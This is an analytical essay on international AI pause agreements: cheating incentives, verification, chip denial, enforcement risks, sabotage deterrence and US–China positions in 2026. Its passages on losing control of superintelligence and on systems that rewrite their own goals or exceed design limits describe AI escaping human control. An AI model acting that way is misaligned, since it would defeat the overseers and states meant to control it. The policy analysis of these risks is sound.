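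The Gulf War is also a convenient example. The United States had a much greater technological advantage over the Taliban than over Iraq, yet it left Afghanistan in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. It was fighting for limited aims and was not willing to do whatever it took to achieve them. Its failure is a good reason not to assume that better weapons guarantee political control, but it would be little comfort to a country facing a superintelligent rival in a war for survival.

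Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, so the race would endanger the security it was supposed to protect. They say the rival might hold off if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. They think a project of the required scale probably could not be kept secret. They also warn that whoever controlled such a system would have unprecedented power at home, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

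The danger of attack applies most clearly to an open race. A covert program avoids it while it stays secret, which may make cheating look safer than racing openly. But discovery could lead to a military strike instead of sanctions, so the danger of attack is part of *L* for a country that cheats.

Loss of control is a more serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because secrecy does not prevent it. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. They add that such an advantage requires a very fast rise in capability, which is when control is most likely to fail. A state that secretly breaks out of a treaty gains nothing if nobody can control the system it builds.

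The same calculation can include the risk of losing control of superintelligence. Suppose controlling it is worth nine times the penalty for being caught, and losing control would be as bad for the cheat as controlling it would be good.

| Chance that the cheat loses control | Expected gain if nobody catches it in time | Chance of being caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9*L* | Over 90% |
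| 25% | 4.5*L* | Over 82% |
| 40% | 1.8*L* | Over 64% |
| 50% | 0 | None |

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each government would rather that everyone held back and would race only if it expected others to. They reject the view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, verification removes the main reason to cheat. Delaney likewise thinks a secret breakout becomes much less tempting if each side can be confident that the others are complying.

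But the figures in the table have to be the estimates of the government deciding whether to cheat. A government that trusts its engineers may put the chance of losing control at 5% when it is really 50%, and so cheat even though the program could well destroy that government. Aschenbrenner is too quick to assume that a government which takes the danger seriously will still want the prize, since one that is worried enough will not. Without strong verification, though, this would deter cheating only if every government able to run a covert program were that worried and stayed that worried through changes of leadership.

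## Whether a violator could be stopped and who would bear the loss

Catching a violator does little good if nobody then makes it stop. Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the defense think tank National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, think nobody would stop a violator and that the United States would bear the loss.

They argue that American companies would more or less obey a pause, because American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They say China has long treated trade agreements this way, enjoying access to foreign markets while preventing others from enforcing the terms in China. They add that China is behind in AI models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They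 conclude that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat", and they put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in authoritarian countries at "essentially zero".

The two countries do differ legally, but inspections are meant for parties that do not trust each other's courts. If inspectors can count the chips in a Chinese data center, it matters less whether a Chinese judge would enforce the treaty. American law, for its part, would bind American labs only while the United States stayed in the agreement. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

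Their point about catching up is stronger, because it holds even if nobody cheats. A ceiling on training stops the leader first and lets everyone else legally catch up. The United States would therefore lose some or all of its lead even if China complied fully.

How much more the United States would lose to a cheat depends on how quickly it could restart. Suppose China secretly ran 100,000 chips for a year. An American developer with two million similar chips could do the same computing in about 18 days. This estimate leaves out any better algorithms the cheat had found. It also assumes that the cheat had not already set off an intelligence explosion and that Washington would act promptly once it knew.

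### Treaties that states broke

Dodge and Hochberg's first precedent is the Treaty of Versailles. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and reported that it was evading the limits on its armed forces, but the Allies withdrew them. In 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription. A few months later, Britain agreed to let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France did not force them out. Dodge and Hochberg rightly blame a lack of political will.

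Using force to enforce a pause would be harder against China, which has nuclear weapons, than it would have been against Germany in 1936. But the other parties could respond to a violation by resuming their own training instead of invading. Britain and France could likewise have responded to Germany by rearming quickly, but they were slow to do it.

In R Street's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), Orrell, Thierer and Meserole used the Soviet biological weapons program to argue against a unilateral halt, although the program broke a treaty that both the United States and the Soviet Union had signed. That treaty, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government suspected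 a weapons program, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments began to understand the program's size only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviet biological weapons program is good evidence that a great power will cheat on a treaty that nobody can check. It is weaker evidence that one would cheat on a treaty with inspectors and a chip registry. The comparison gets closer as algorithms improve, because AI work could then be done at a small site, which would be about as easy to hide as a biology laboratory. Dodge and Hochberg add that a country that obeys a treaty stops learning about the banned weapons while a country that cheats learns more. That did happen with biological weapons, but the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage because the United States kept its nuclear deterrent.

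Other countries have also caught violations and got them reversed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar was gone, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Taiwan, which had joined the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, worked secretly toward a bomb until the deputy head of its nuclear institute, a CIA informant, left for the United States in January 1988. Under American pressure, Taiwan shut the program down within months.

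Neither case closely matches China. Taiwan depended on American protection. The radar dispute took six years to resolve, which was tolerable because one radar could not win a war. Washington can be slow even when it only has to leave a treaty. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not withdraw until 2019. A delay like that could be disastrous in a field where a few months' lead might matter.

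### Denying chips instead of limiting them

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to act alone, or with its allies, to keep AI technology from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The controls would cover chips, chip-making tools, cloud access, software and skilled people, and even "the chips already in the wild". They cite estimates that the West's hold on these chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. They also want America to develop AI as fast as possible in the meantime.

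This is hard to reconcile with their case against a treaty. They write that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", and then propose to control most of the same things. Denial also requires someone to track chips, often in countries that have little interest in doing so. Smuggling and rented cloud access, which they cite as objections to a treaty, are also ways around their own policy. Both arguments appear in the middle section of the article. According to a footnote, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote that section from ideas developed in a conversation with one co-author.

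A good reply is that export controls need no cooperation from China and can still work if some chips get through. If China got a tenth of the chips it wants under export controls, American labs would still have all of theirs. During a pause, however, those same chips could be the only ones doing forbidden training, and that could be enough to defeat the treaty.

But a treaty would give inspectors access that export officials lack. Officials trying to keep chips from China have to trace them through shell companies in third countries, while the Chinese government helps the buyer. Inspectors under a treaty could visit declared data centers in China and demand to see suspicious ones. China could refuse, but the other parties would take a refusal as a warning.

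American chip controls seem so far to have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. In January 2026 officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said the controls were holding them back, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026), though one analyst thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy more Nvidia chips. Later that year, according to Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026), an Alibaba Cloud manager said China still lagged in computing power but was only "100 days behind" in frontier models. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cited a Stanford comparison that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March.

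Denial may keep China behind, but it does not slow American labs, so it cannot replace a pause for anyone who fears that those labs could lose control of what they build.

### The danger of enforcement that works

Belrose expected a pause to drive research underground, but also worried about a pause that governments could enforce. Belrose thought enforcement would require a global government, which would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this argument at greater length in 2023, against a pause with no end date.

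Barnett compared a ban on AI to the effort to eliminate tax havens, which has failed for years because a country that refuses to cooperate attracts so much money. A country that defied an AI ban could gain far more. Training also keeps getting cheaper. Barnett thought that 10^24 operations, which then cost about $1 million, might eventually be enough to train a human-level system. To maintain a ban for decades, governments would have to monitor small laboratories as well as large data centers, and stop people from publishing useful ideas. Barnett expected this to require something like a worldwide police state, whose effects on society could outlast the ban. He accepted that a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but did not think anyone had shown that such a catastrophe was coming.

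The two objections are hard for supporters of a pause to answer together, because weak enforcement lets cheats win and strong enforcement is dangerous in itself. How hard depends on how long the pause lasts. Inspecting data centers and chip factories for a few years is far less intrusive than policing everyone with a computer. The objection that enforcement would lead to tyranny becomes serious when a pause lasts long enough for dangerous training to be possible on ordinary computers.

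### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a halt that could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI researchers' plan for enforcing one. Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first members of its governing council.

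The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared ones.

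The coalition would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Without this ban, a training run below 10^24 operations could become as dangerous as the larger ones the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

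This is partly an answer to Barnett. Scher and colleagues hope that stopping the research will avoid the need to monitor home computers, which they call morally undesirable. They also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a successful superintelligence project might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence soon. Even then, the research ban is the part of the plan most open to abuse, because officials would have to decide which ideas people may work on, and the ban could last for decades.

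After a breach, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the project. These steps are plausible against a small country. But if China were the violator, the council's two most powerful members would be on opposite sides, and the United States would have to organize the response with whichever partners would join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a covert state program could defeat the agreement, and that leaders might have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

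They also chose to leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using current AI, although destroying the chips and factories could add a decade or more to the time a violator would need.

### Threatening sabotage

Schmidt, who had opposed the 2023 pause because it would help China, later backed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They rejected a voluntary moratorium partly because, without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work.

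They proposed deterrence instead, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and quiet interference in training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. If every government expected this, none would have much to gain from such a bid.

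The threat of sabotage works only if a state knows about the other side's project and has a good enough idea of how advanced it is to judge when to strike. Anyone who thinks covert programs are undetectable therefore has to doubt this strategy as well as a treaty. Sabotage needs no inspectors, and a government could act on evidence that would never persuade an international council. But acting on weak evidence could mean attacking a harmless data center and starting a war between nuclear powers. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, so the strategy would be safer with some of the verification that a treaty needs.

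### Agreement without trust

Supporters of a treaty do not claim that Washington and Beijing would trust each other. The Soviet and American governments limited their missiles while each assumed that the other might cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise holds that checks have to give each country justified confidence without relying on the others to police themselves. It suggests that officials from several signatory countries could staff the inspecting body.

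China might have as much reason as the United States to want inspections. Scher and Thiergart imagine an American company that builds a system able to do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears what comes next and threatens war, and the two governments agree to let China verify that American development has slowed. China might get older models or a share of the economic gains in return. Most of the monitoring would take place in the United States, because most of the chips are there.

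Some Chinese scientists have expressed fears that would support such a deal. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction. MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, and a scientist's warning does not commit the Chinese government to anything. But the warning does count against Dodge and Hochberg's assumption that China could want an agreement only to cheat.

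### The positions in late 2026

Leading American labs began to ask for a slowdown in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not call for a full stop. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him within days, as Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reported. Anthropic has attached conditions to a pause. A commentary from Fudan University describes a company report in which leading labs in several countries would have to stop together, under effective verification. The commentary takes this to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part.

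According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei's essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He therefore asked for restraint and for something close to Dodge and Hochberg's chip denial at the same time. That may be prudent while no agreement exists, but it made it easy for Beijing to dismiss the slowdown as a way to protect America's lead.

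Neither the American nor the Chinese government was interested in a slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that President Trump said the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Eric Xu, chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, said Chinese labs could not yet perceive the dangers that American labs were reporting and should build faster.

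In November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Chinese advisers responded at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the South China Morning Post's report of their remarks, published the next day. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

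These reactions are hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg cite Beijing's 2025 plan for global AI governance, but that plan called for cooperation and shared rules, not a halt. A government hoping to trap America in a pause would have had good reason to welcome Amodei's essay. For now, China seems more likely to refuse to sign an agreement than to sign one and cheat.

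The advisers left some room for agreement. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are among those pause supporters fear most. Gong wanted the law to require developers to report accidents. After Trump and Xi met in September, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both is unclear, and the officials expected to work on them do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.
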